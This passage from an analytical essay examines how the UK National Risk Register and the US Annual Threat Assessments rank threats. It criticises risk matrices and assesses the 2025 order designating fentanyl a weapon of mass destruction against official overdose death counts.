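| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
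| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood and deaths both rise about fivefold with each step up the scale, but costs rise tenfold. The lowest score therefore equates one death with about £1 million of damage, while the highest equates 1,000 deaths with £10 billion, or £10 million per death. This values a death ten times more highly in the largest disasters than in the smallest, though officials may not have intended it.

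### Nuclear war on the grid

One kind of nuclear war appears on the public grid. Officials call it "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", meaning that one state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. The 2025 scenario is a limited nuclear conflict between two states. In 2026 the risk scores 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood (a 1% to 5% chance), the same as heatwaves and coastal, river and surface water flooding.

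The impact score is low because officials mainly count effects inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The 2025 entry lists disruption to British businesses, British citizens who need help in the region, refugees, and tension between communities in Britain with ties to the countries at war. It doesn't mention cooling or lost harvests, which could affect Britain through food prices. The smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would kill 27 million people directly, but it could share a cell with a heatwave that killed 1,000 people in Britain. Counting this way makes sense for planning how to house refugees, but it would be a poor guide to how hard diplomats should work to prevent the war.

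It is unclear whether the two-year or the five-year period applies, because a state that fires by mistake still intends to fire. A 1% to 5% chance is about 0.2% to 1% a year if it covers five years, and about 0.5% to 2.5% a year if it covers two. Both ranges include the 0.68% a year that specialists gave in 1997 for any use of nuclear weapons in combat, although the register's scenario is narrower.

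The 2025 edition put the same risk one band higher, at 5% to 25%, which is at least 1% a year and possibly more than 5%. The upper part of that range is hard to reconcile with 77 years in which no nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear strike on another, so the 2026 figure is more believable, but the guide doesn't explain the change. Other scores have changed more. The impact score for the loss of drinking water rose from 1 (minor) in 2025 to 5 (catastrophic) in 2026, after new analysis showed much worse effects on essential services.

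A nuclear attack on Britain itself has no public score. In the 2023 entry *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, the Cabinet Office withheld the position of even a non-nuclear attack and noted that a separate nuclear scenario existed at a higher classification. The 2025 edition repeated the note. The most significant risks listed in the 2026 guide include a conventional attack on the UK mainland but not a nuclear one. The guide adds that some highly sensitive areas are unpublished or not listed individually. The minister Darren Jones said the register summarises "all but the most sensitive, classified risks", as Pashby (2026) reports in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*.

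The government has been more open in the past. Its 2010 National Security Strategy sorted risks into three tiers and put an attack on Britain by another state using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the second. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed scenario could show an enemy what Britain is unprepared for. But secrecy means the public grid leaves out what may be the deadliest risk the country faces, so an empty cell doesn't show that no risk belongs there.

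### Climate change and the separate list

Climate change affects the register through the risk of particular events. According to the guide, extreme heat has become more likely, and the number of English properties at risk of flooding could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050. But the likelihood bands are wide, so a risk can grow without changing band. If warming doubled the chance of the worst-case flood from 2% to 4%, for example, the flood would stay in the same cell.

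The five-year period also excludes most of the harm from today's emissions. In September 2025 the government was asked in Parliament how it had considered climate tipping points when it updated the register. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that the register covers acute risks likely to occur in the next two to five years and recognises climate change as a driver of chronic risk.

Chronic risks were last in the register in 2020. The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that it had left them out to make the register as useful as possible to people who plan for emergencies, and that it was setting up a separate process. The result was first an internal, classified document, and then the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published that July. It covers 26 risks in seven themes:

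| Theme | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | Terrorism, organised crime |
| Technology and cyber security | 5 | Artificial intelligence, reliance on digital platforms |
| Geopolitical | 2 | State threats |
| Environmental | 4 | Climate change, biodiversity loss |
| Societal | 3 | Demographic change, disinformation |
| Biosecurity | 6 | Antibiotic resistance, foodborne disease |
| Economic | 3 | Reliance on global supply chains |

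The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, chose the risks after consulting officials and outside experts. They analysed 25 of them and put the remaining one, end-to-end encryption, under review. For each risk, they reviewed the published evidence and had academics challenge it. They then used existing government scenarios or ran workshops to explore how the risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each entry describes the present situation, possible futures, links to other risks and examples of what could reduce the harm.

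The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not score or rank the risks, on the grounds that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the usual assessment of probability and impact less effective. It suggests that businesses and other organisations pick several risks, perhaps at random, and write a scenario in which they combine. They would then follow the scenario from one year ahead to 20 or more and choose their three most important responses, without ranking the risks themselves.

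Officials could drop the likelihood scale for climate change and still estimate the size of the harm. The government is right that the scale doesn't suit a risk that is already happening, since a score of 5 would be true but not useful. Epidemiologists estimate yearly deaths due to warming, and RAND's assessment gave probabilities for different amounts of warming this century. Officials could produce a table of expected yearly harm, with wide ranges, for climate change and probably for antibiotic resistance and foodborne disease. This would be much harder for "challenges to international institutions", and requiring one method to work for all 26 risks may have ruled out numbers for the few that could have had them.

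### Where drugs would go

Neither the 89 risks in the 2025 register nor the 26 in the Chronic Risks Analysis include an entry for drug use, overdoses or dependence. The closest entry is "changes in the nature of serious and organised crime", which would include drug trafficking. According to Defence Online (2026), the 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in democracy and cyber attacks on police systems. None of the new risks it names concerns drugs.

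Drugs are omitted even though they kill enough people to get the register's top score for deaths. The Office for National Statistics counted 5,448 deaths from drug poisoning registered in England and Wales in 2023, more than five times the number at which that score begins. A similar number of deaths is practically certain in the next five years. On deaths alone, drugs would score 5 for impact and 5 for likelihood, and no risk on the public 2026 grid has both scores. A pandemic, one of the government's most significant risks, scores 5 for impact but 4 for likelihood.

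Leaving drug deaths off a list of emergencies is reasonable, as it was in the American Act. Their absence from the chronic list is harder to explain, because its definition covers long-term challenges that erode "our economy, community, way of life and/or national security". Drug dependence does at least some of that, and the list includes other health problems. Perhaps officials saw drugs as a problem that the health and interior ministries already handle, but ministries already handle terrorism too, and it is on both lists.

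Part of the drug problem could qualify as an acute risk. A batch of heroin contaminated with a much stronger synthetic opioid could kill hundreds of people in a few weeks and would require an emergency response from the police, hospitals and laboratories. Officials have written a scenario for contaminated food and could write one for contaminated drugs. This would be timely because dealers may switch to synthetic opioids as stocks of Afghan heroin run out.

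### What is wrong with risk matrices

Businesses and governments commonly use grids of likelihood and impact, called risk matrices. The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against them in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One problem is what he called range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating.

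The register's own bands show how this happens. Take three invented risks and, for simplicity, score their impact by deaths alone.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Cell (impact, likelihood) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 220 | 4, 3 | 2.4 |
| B | 4.9% | 980 | 4, 3 | 48 |
| C | 4.9% | 190 | 3, 3 | 9.3 |

A and B are in the same cell, though B's expected deaths are 20 times A's. C has nearly four times A's expected deaths, even though it is a row lower and looks less serious. The different time periods can widen the gap between A and B. If A is an accident, its 2.4 expected deaths are spread over five years, and if B is an attack, its 48 fall within two. B then causes 24 expected deaths a year and A 0.48, a ratio of 50. Readers have to convert both to yearly rates before they can make the "like-for-like comparison" between malicious and other risks that the government says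 the common scale allows.

The outermost bands are open-ended, so the problem is worst for the most extreme risks. Suppose a radiation leak that would kill 2,000 people and a nuclear attack that would kill 10 million each have a 0.1% chance. Both belong in the same cell, in the top row and first column, although their expected deaths are 2 and 10,000.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than guessing when the more severe hazards are the less likely ones, as is often true of disasters. In his example, probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both values are below 0.5 and higher if either is above 0.5. Suppose every hazard's probability equals 0.75 minus its consequence. A hazard with a consequence of 0.6 has a probability of 0.15 and an expected harm of 0.09, while one at 0.375 on both has an expected harm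 of about 0.14, yet the matrix rates the first hazard higher. Whenever the matrix rates two hazards on that line differently, the one with less expected harm gets the higher rating, so a manager who trusted the ratings would always choose the wrong one.

The British grid is better designed than that. Because likelihood and deaths both rise about fivefold per step, moving one row up and one column to the left leaves expected deaths roughly unchanged. Readers can therefore treat each diagonal as a rough line of equal expected deaths and, except in the open-ended bands, be wrong by a factor of 10 or 20 rather than thousands. Costs don't follow this pattern because they rise tenfold per row.

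To protect sensitive details, officials group some attacks and plot the average of their scores, which can also understate the number of deaths. Suppose one attack would kill 5,000 people (a score of 5) and another 100 (a score of 3). The average score is 4, which stands for at most 1,000 deaths, but the average number of deaths is 2,550.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who studied risk matrices from the oil and gas industry, showed in 2013 that the order of the risks can depend on arbitrary design choices, such as where one band ends and the next begins. Moving the line between scores of 3 and 4 from 200 deaths to 180 would move risk C up into the same cell as A and B, even though the risks themselves would be unchanged.

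### What a single scenario leaves out

Even a grid with exact numbers wouldn't give the expected harm, because each point stands for only one version of a risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that over five years a country has a 50% chance of an ordinary flood that kills 10 people, a 3% chance of a severe one that kills 500 and a 0.1% chance of an extreme one that kills 20,000. The expected deaths are 5, 15 and 20, or 40 in total. If officials choose the severe flood as the reasonable worst case, the grid reflects only 15 of the 40 and leaves out the 20 from the extreme flood, which they judged too unlikely. The omission matters little for rail accidents, which have a natural upper limit, but a great deal for pandemics, warming and war, where much of the expected harm may come from unlikely extreme cases.

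A scenario can also describe the wrong kind of event. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, because officials expected plans for flu to work for other airborne diseases. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials have since added more varied scenarios. The 2026 register's pandemic scenario assumes an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill.

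Dots on a grid look more certain than the estimates behind them. Officials try to correct for this by giving each score a confidence rating and, in the individual entries, drawing lines from the dot to show how far the likelihood and impact could plausibly vary. The combined grid, where readers compare risks, omits those lines.

### The case for the register

Defenders of the register can answer most of this criticism by pointing to what emergency planners need. Preparing for floods also helps planners prepare for a power cut, because both can leave people cold, without water and in need of shelter. Similarly, a hospital that can cope with mass casualties is useful whatever caused the casualties. The 2025 edition describes the listed risks as a representative sample, chosen so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share.

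For that purpose, a scenario has to be bad enough to test the plan and plausible enough to justify the cost, so it hardly matters that two risks in one cell differ 20-fold in expected harm. For example, planners can learn from the entry for nuclear miscalculation, but not from a figure for expected deaths, that they would need staff who can monitor radiation, help for people in the affected region and border officers ready for more refugees.

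The government has also warned against using its ratings to set budgets. The UK government's *Factsheet2 National Security Risk Assessment*, which explained the three tiers of 2010, states that higher priority "does not automatically mean greater resources", because some capabilities cost more than others. Cox would agree on this point, because a matrix contains no information about what a measure costs or how much risk it removes, so it can't show where the next pound would do the most good. Caulkins and colleagues made the same criticism of ranking drugs by harm.

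This defence works against anyone who wants to use the register to divide a national budget. It is weaker against Cox's point that a matrix compares risks badly, because the government invites people to make those comparisons. The 2026 guide says the common scales let businesses and planners "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and it identifies the country's most significant risks by likelihood and impact. A company that moved money from flood defences to backup generators because of where the risks sat on the matrix would be following that advice.

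The government could fix much of this with little extra work by publishing a yearly probability and a range of deaths beside each dot. Its analysts must already have estimated these figures to assign the scores. Planners would lose nothing, and readers could see whether two risks in the same cell differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

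## The US threat assessments of 2025 and 2026 and the fentanyl order

American intelligence agencies also publish a list of national threats, but without the likelihood bands and impact scores in the British register. Federal law requires this Annual Threat Assessment. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, prepares it with the other agencies, whose leaders then answer questions about it before the intelligence committees of Congress. The assessment's themes stay largely the same from year to year, according to *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

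In March 2025 the agencies put drug cartels first in their annual threat assessment, apparently for the first time in its nearly 20-year history, according to Lyngaas in *Trump administration highlights drug cartels as major national security threat*. They also left out climate change, which had appeared every year for more than a decade, as Sikorsky (2025) pointed out in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*.

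The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) kept both changes in its next assessment. The assessment opens with threats to the American homeland, listing drug traffickers first, followed by other gangs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. The agencies expect the number of nuclear and conventional missiles that could strike the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

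### Whether coming first means ranking first

Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, treated the new order of threats in the 2025 assessment as a ranking, saying it listed foreign drug traffickers as "the very first threat to our country" (Michigan Public, 2025). *Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), from the Sobieski Institute, a Polish think tank, also treats the US assessment as showing how the agencies rank threats.

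The agencies' own explanations of the order are more modest. The 2025 assessment is organized by actor, starting with non-state groups, according to its foreword, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2025)* (2025). The 2026 edition covers the homeland first, then the rest by type of threat and by region. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees the agencies, told senators that it was "following the structure of priorities laid out in the National Security Strategy", the president's statement of his security goals.

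The sections can't be in order of severity, because the Arctic comes before cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and hardly anyone thinks the Arctic threats are the greater danger. ODNI told senators that hostile states present a risk "broader in scope" than gangs and terrorists do. Musto reports in *Climate change taken off America's global threat list for the first time* that Tulsi Gabbard, who presented the 2025 assessment as Director of National Intelligence, had said a year earlier that the "true existential threat to humanity" was nuclear war. A critic wrote in Asia Times that cartels "hardly warrant their lead billing" when Trump so often warns of a world war.

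The order of the threats shows what the administration wants to deal with first. A president is entitled to set priorities, but the list isn't independent evidence that those priorities are right, because the agencies arranged it to match them.

The agencies give no probability for a nuclear war, so comparing it with fentanyl requires an estimate from elsewhere. By the agencies' count, synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025. A nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans (a round number for illustration) would have the same expected annual toll if its probability were 0.038% a year. In the 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, the superforecasters' median implied a probability of about 0.05% a year for a war that kills more than 10 million people anywhere, and the specialists' implied about 0.25%. If one in five of those wars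 killed 100 million Americans, the annual probability of such a war would be 0.01% on the superforecasters' figure and 0.05% on the specialists'. Nuclear war would then have a higher expected toll than fentanyl only on the specialists' figure.

### Leaving out climate change

In March 2025, Senator Angus King asked Gabbard why the assessment didn't mention climate change. She answered that it concentrated on "the most extreme and critical direct threats to our national security", and that awareness of the environment was a given. She said she didn't recall telling staff to avoid the subject.

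Her answer has a reasonable argument behind it. A list of every problem doesn't help anyone set priorities, and the assessment deals mainly with the coming year, in which warming will change little. Even the 2009 assessment, which Sikorsky quotes approvingly, judged that climate change would affect the United States mostly indirectly, through its effects on other countries. Britain also leaves climate change off its list of emergencies, though it publishes a separate list for slow harms.

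But the agencies don't apply the one-year limit consistently. The 2026 assessment covers forecast missile numbers for 2035, China's goals for 2049, the cost of Europe's ageing population, and a code-breaking quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. Its introduction also allows for threats that early attention might keep from growing, and climate change fits that description fairly well.

Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, found that the new edition came closest to discussing climate change in a sentence on migration. The agencies expect extreme weather to keep pushing people out of poor countries, particularly in Central America, by damaging their economies and food supplies. The assessment therefore treats extreme weather as a concern when it might bring migrants to the American border. Its homeland section doesn't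 mention the typhoons that devastated American military sites in Guam or the rogue waves that did the same in Kwajalein, both of which Sikorsky had listed the year before.

Her best example is the Arctic. The agencies describe Russia and China preparing for more shipping as northern routes become more accessible, but they never explain why the routes are opening. Predicting how soon ships could use the routes requires a forecast of sea ice, so the omission weakens the analysis even for readers who care only about Russia and China.

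Sikorsky also sees political pressure. In 2025 Gabbard cut back the office on the National Intelligence Council that covered climate and the environment, saying it pushed a "political agenda" contrary to the president's national security priorities. That complaint would be fair if the analysts were campaigning, but disagreement with a president's priorities is not evidence of bad analysis, and intelligence agencies are supposed to report threats a president would rather not hear about. They warned about climate change during Trump's first term, most fully in 2019. Sikorsky writes for the Center for Climate and Security, which exists to draw attention to this subject, but the earlier assessments are public and support the point.

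### The order of 15 December 2025

Trump went beyond listing drugs first when he signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl and the core chemicals used to make it as weapons of mass destruction. No president had classified a narcotic that way before, according to Jacobson (2025) of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

In the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), Trump called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" because two milligrams can kill, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of Americans had died from overdoses. He argued that fentanyl sales pay for assassinations, terrorism and insurgencies, and that the two main cartels are in armed conflict over territory. He also warned that an organised enemy could use fentanyl in a large terrorist attack.

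The order gives specific tasks to five departments:

| Department | Task |
|---|---|
| Justice | Investigate and prosecute trafficking, and seek longer sentences where appropriate |
| State and Treasury | Act against the assets and banks of people involved in the trade |
| War (formerly Defense) and Justice | Decide whether the threat justifies lending military resources to law enforcement |
| War and Homeland Security | Add fentanyl to military plans for chemical incidents at home |
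| Homeland Security | Find smuggling networks with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction |

The military task relies on section 282 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the armed forces help the Justice Department in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. The section requires a serious threat to American interests and bars soldiers from making arrests or taking part in searches and seizures. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, told Jacobson that Congress wrote it with an attack like that of 11 September 2001 in mind.

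An executive order cannot change a statute, and federal criminal law defines a weapon of mass destruction as a bomb or similar device, a weapon that uses toxic chemicals, a biological agent or toxin, or a weapon designed to release dangerous radiation. Jacobson concluded that this definition would have to expand to include fentanyl. The order's last section makes its tasks subject to existing law and available funding. The order covers only fentanyl that people make, sell or hold for sale illegally, so it does not affect medical fentanyl.

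### The president's figure and the official counts

At the signing, Trump claimed that "200 to 300,000 people die every year that we know of", according to Scripps News' *Trump declares fentanyl a 'weapon of mass destruction'* (2025). Jacobson found that about 42,000 people died from synthetic opioids other than methadone in the year to April 2025, so Trump's figure was five to seven times too high.

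It was also about two to three times the highest toll ever recorded for all drugs together. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) puts that peak in the 12 months to August 2023. The counts come from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) gives the CDC's final figures for 2023 and 2024, and the agency's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives its estimate for 2025.

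| Period | Drugs counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Year to August 2023 | All | 112,418 |
| 2023 | All | 105,007 |
| 2024 | All | 79,384 |
| 2025 | All | 69,973 |
| Year to April 2026 | All | 66,937 |
| Year to October 2024 | Synthetic opioids | More than 52,000 |
| Year to April 2025 | Synthetic opioids | About 42,000 |
| Year to September 2025 | Synthetic opioids | More than 38,000 |

The order's phrase "hundreds of thousands" is accurate as a total over many years. The two threat assessments alone imply about 165,000 deaths from synthetic opioids in roughly three years.

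The 2025 figure was almost 14% below the CDC's estimate of 81,313 for 2024, which was slightly above the final count. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* explains that recent figures are adjusted for unfinished investigations and include foreign residents who die in the United States, whom the final figures exclude. The same death can also appear under several drugs, so adding the totals for fentanyl, cocaine and methamphetamine would count some deaths more than once.

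### Is fentanyl a weapon?

Terrance Cole, who heads the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), defended the order in *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) by calling fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case". Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Jacobson that the designation was plausible. He called the number of deaths staggering and noted that many victims don't know they have taken the drug.

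Supporters can also point out that fentanyl comes from organised suppliers. The intelligence agencies name Mexican cartels as the main producers for the American market and say their chemicals and equipment come mostly from China and India. Financial sanctions and intelligence methods designed for tracking weapons programmes could plausibly help against such a supply chain.

Fentanyl's possible use as a weapon has a precedent. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas that experts believe was related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre seized by Chechen rebels. More than 100 rebels and hostages died from the gas and from poor medical care afterwards. But a state used that gas, and American law already covers weapons that use toxic chemicals. The designation is therefore hardly needed to deal with a terrorist attack with fentanyl, and it mainly affects ordinary trafficking. In 2019 John Caves, of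 the National Defense University, favoured military defences against fentanyl and action under the Chemical Weapons Convention but saw no need for the Pentagon to adopt the label.

The two-milligram argument is weaker than it sounds because the number of lethal doses is a poor guide to how many people will die. Officers seized more than 11,000 pounds of fentanyl at the Mexican border in 2025. If pure, that would be about 2.5 billion lethal doses, enough to kill every American seven times. But street fentanyl is heavily diluted, and buyers are trying to get high without dying.

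Brendan Green, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, thought it "not even close to reasonable" to call fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can kill large numbers of people at once, whether or not the victims did anything to expose themselves, whereas fentanyl kills people one by one, and someone who has nothing to do with illegal drugs is unlikely to be exposed to it. Jacobson added that bullets and cyanide also kill people but are not put in this category. If a high death toll were enough, tobacco would qualify too, since it kills more people than fentanyl.

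Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) objected that overdoses call for public health measures and that the order could lead to militarised policing and abusive military action. The order gives specific tasks to five departments, but none to the health department.

The Drug Policy Alliance (2026), which campaigns against the drug war, warned that spending on military tactics leaves less money for treatment and lengthens waiting lists. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Drug overdose deaths declined in 2025* that the federal government has eliminated $1.7 billion in block grants and $350 million for preventing addiction and overdoses, and that the agency responsible for addiction services has lost half its staff in two years. Calling fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction hasn't protected funding for addiction services and overdose prevention, but the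 government could have made these cuts without the order, so they don't show that the order took money from treatment.

### Why overdose deaths fell

The case for enforcement or treatment depends partly on why yearly overdose deaths have fallen by 40% since the summer of 2023. In 2025 the intelligence agencies suggested that wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, might explain a 33% fall in deaths from synthetic opioids. But in 2026 ODNI said a further 30% fall had happened "under President Trump's leadership" and credited pressure on the supply chain with making fentanyl weaker.

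Between the peak and the year to April 2026, the yearly toll fell by about 45,500. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office. Enforcement in 2025 may have helped the decline continue, but it can't have started it.

Supply may still have been the main cause. In January 2026 Peter Reuter, one of the critics of the British drug ranking, and several colleagues published a paper arguing that fentanyl had become scarcer. According to Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026), they used DEA figures showing that fentanyl's purity rose early in the pandemic and fell after 2022, and a jump in 2023 in the number of American Reddit users reporting a "drought". They linked both to steps against sales of drug-making chemicals that the Chinese government took that year at the urging of American officials. Nobody outside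 China knows exactly what those steps were, and the paper is somewhat speculative, though Reuter said "we thought we could make a case".

Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, which Reuter co-wrote, adds that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl have been almost flat. The fall in deaths involving cocaine and methamphetamine must therefore come mostly from people who had also taken fentanyl. This counts against broad explanations, such as a general drop in drug use. It doesn't separate the effect of supply from the effects of treatment or naloxone, because naloxone and medicines such as methadone work only against opioids.

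Regional differences offer a better test of the supply explanation. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues measured fentanyl in the urine of people in addiction treatment between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Concentrations fell by 65% in the South, 38% in the Northeast and 34% in the Midwest. In the West they fell by 59% until late 2024 and then rose by 268%, ending about 50% above their starting level. Over the same period, the evidence at death scenes in the West shifted from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado all had at least 10% more overdose deaths in 2025, while almost every other state had fewer. People in treatment aren't typical of all users, but deaths rose in the region where the drug became more potent, as that explanation predicts.

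The evidence that naloxone caused the fall in deaths is weaker. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) reports that naloxone use hasn't risen relative to the number of overdoses since 2023. If naloxone had caused the fall, rescuers should have been reversing a growing share of overdoses. Naloxone may still save many lives. If it prevents half of the deaths that would otherwise occur, withdrawing it would double the toll, even if its use isn't rising.

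The number of people at risk has also shrunk. *Structural Drivers of the Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths in the US* used a model to show that a falling at-risk population, together with a death rate that had stopped rising, could produce the recent decline in deaths. Some people probably recovered or never started using drugs, but many others died. About a quarter of a million Americans have died of overdoses since the 2023 peak.

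Dasgupta warns against attributing the decline in deaths to any single cause. Deaths peaked in eight states in 2020, in another 17 in 2021 and in 20 more before the middle of 2023, so a shock in 2023 can't explain why they first began to fall in most of the country. The increases also followed the waves of COVID-19, and murders have fallen steeply since 2022, which suggests that the end of the pandemic played a part. But deaths from stimulants stayed flat, so the end of the pandemic is probably not the whole explanation.

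Jennings (2026) reports in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that the CDC names naloxone, treatment and changes in the drug supply as possible causes of the fall in overdose deaths but hasn't estimated how much each contributed. At present, the best evidence is for weaker fentanyl and a smaller population at risk. That supports the order's aim of cutting off the chemicals but not its label, because the Chinese action that may have helped came through ordinary diplomacy two years before the order. Beijing also agreed to further export limits in October 2025, before the order. The Drug Policy Alliance fears that tension with China could end this cooperation.

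### What the label has changed

The term "weapon of mass destruction" normally describes weapons that have rarely or never been used in attacks, and it is powerful partly because people dread such attacks. Trump applied it to fentanyl, which kills about 100 Americans a day. By measured harm, he was right that no bomb does what fentanyl does. But governments guard nuclear weapons because a single failure could kill millions, however few people the weapons killed last year, and that risk justifies extreme efforts to stop every transfer.

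Drug officers may let a small sale go ahead so that they can follow the sellers to their suppliers. According to *The DEA Is Letting Fentanyl Hit the Streets Instead of Seizing It* (Wilkins, 2026), an Associated Press investigation found that DEA agents knowingly let at least 1.4 million fentanyl pills change hands between August 2024 and April 2025 while they built larger cases. The tactic is controversial even in drug cases, and New Mexico's governor compared it to negotiating with an arsonist. It would be indefensible if each pill were part of a weapon of mass destruction. Those sales happened before the fentanyl order, so they don't show whether the DEA has changed its methods since.

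The intelligence agencies hadn't adopted the new category by March 2026. Their assessment that month discusses fentanyl under border security and doesn't mention it in the section on weapons of mass destruction, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Military action against traffickers didn't depend on the label either. By the time Trump signed the order, American forces had already carried out about two dozen strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. Much of that campaign concerned Venezuela, although most of the fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico. Anthony Clark Arend, a professor of international law at Georgetown University, told Jacobson that the order has no meaning under international law, which allows force only against an actual or imminent armed attack. Green thought the order might help the administration win public support for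 military action, but presidents already claimed very broad powers to use force without it.

Overdose deaths have kept falling since the order, at about the same pace as before. The total for the 12 months to April 2026 was about 3,000 lower than for 2025, so about 3,000 fewer people died in the first four months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That is a drop of roughly 13% if deaths were spread evenly through 2025, compared with almost 14% for 2025 as a whole. Four months is too short to judge the order, and a prosecution or a bank sanction may take years to affect supply.

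The national figures also don't show local increases in deaths. Jennings compared the year to March 2025 with the year to March 2026 and found more deaths in 430 counties and fewer in 842. Nearly half of all counties had no usable figures. Rio Arriba County in New Mexico had 173 deaths per 100,000 people, about nine times the national rate.
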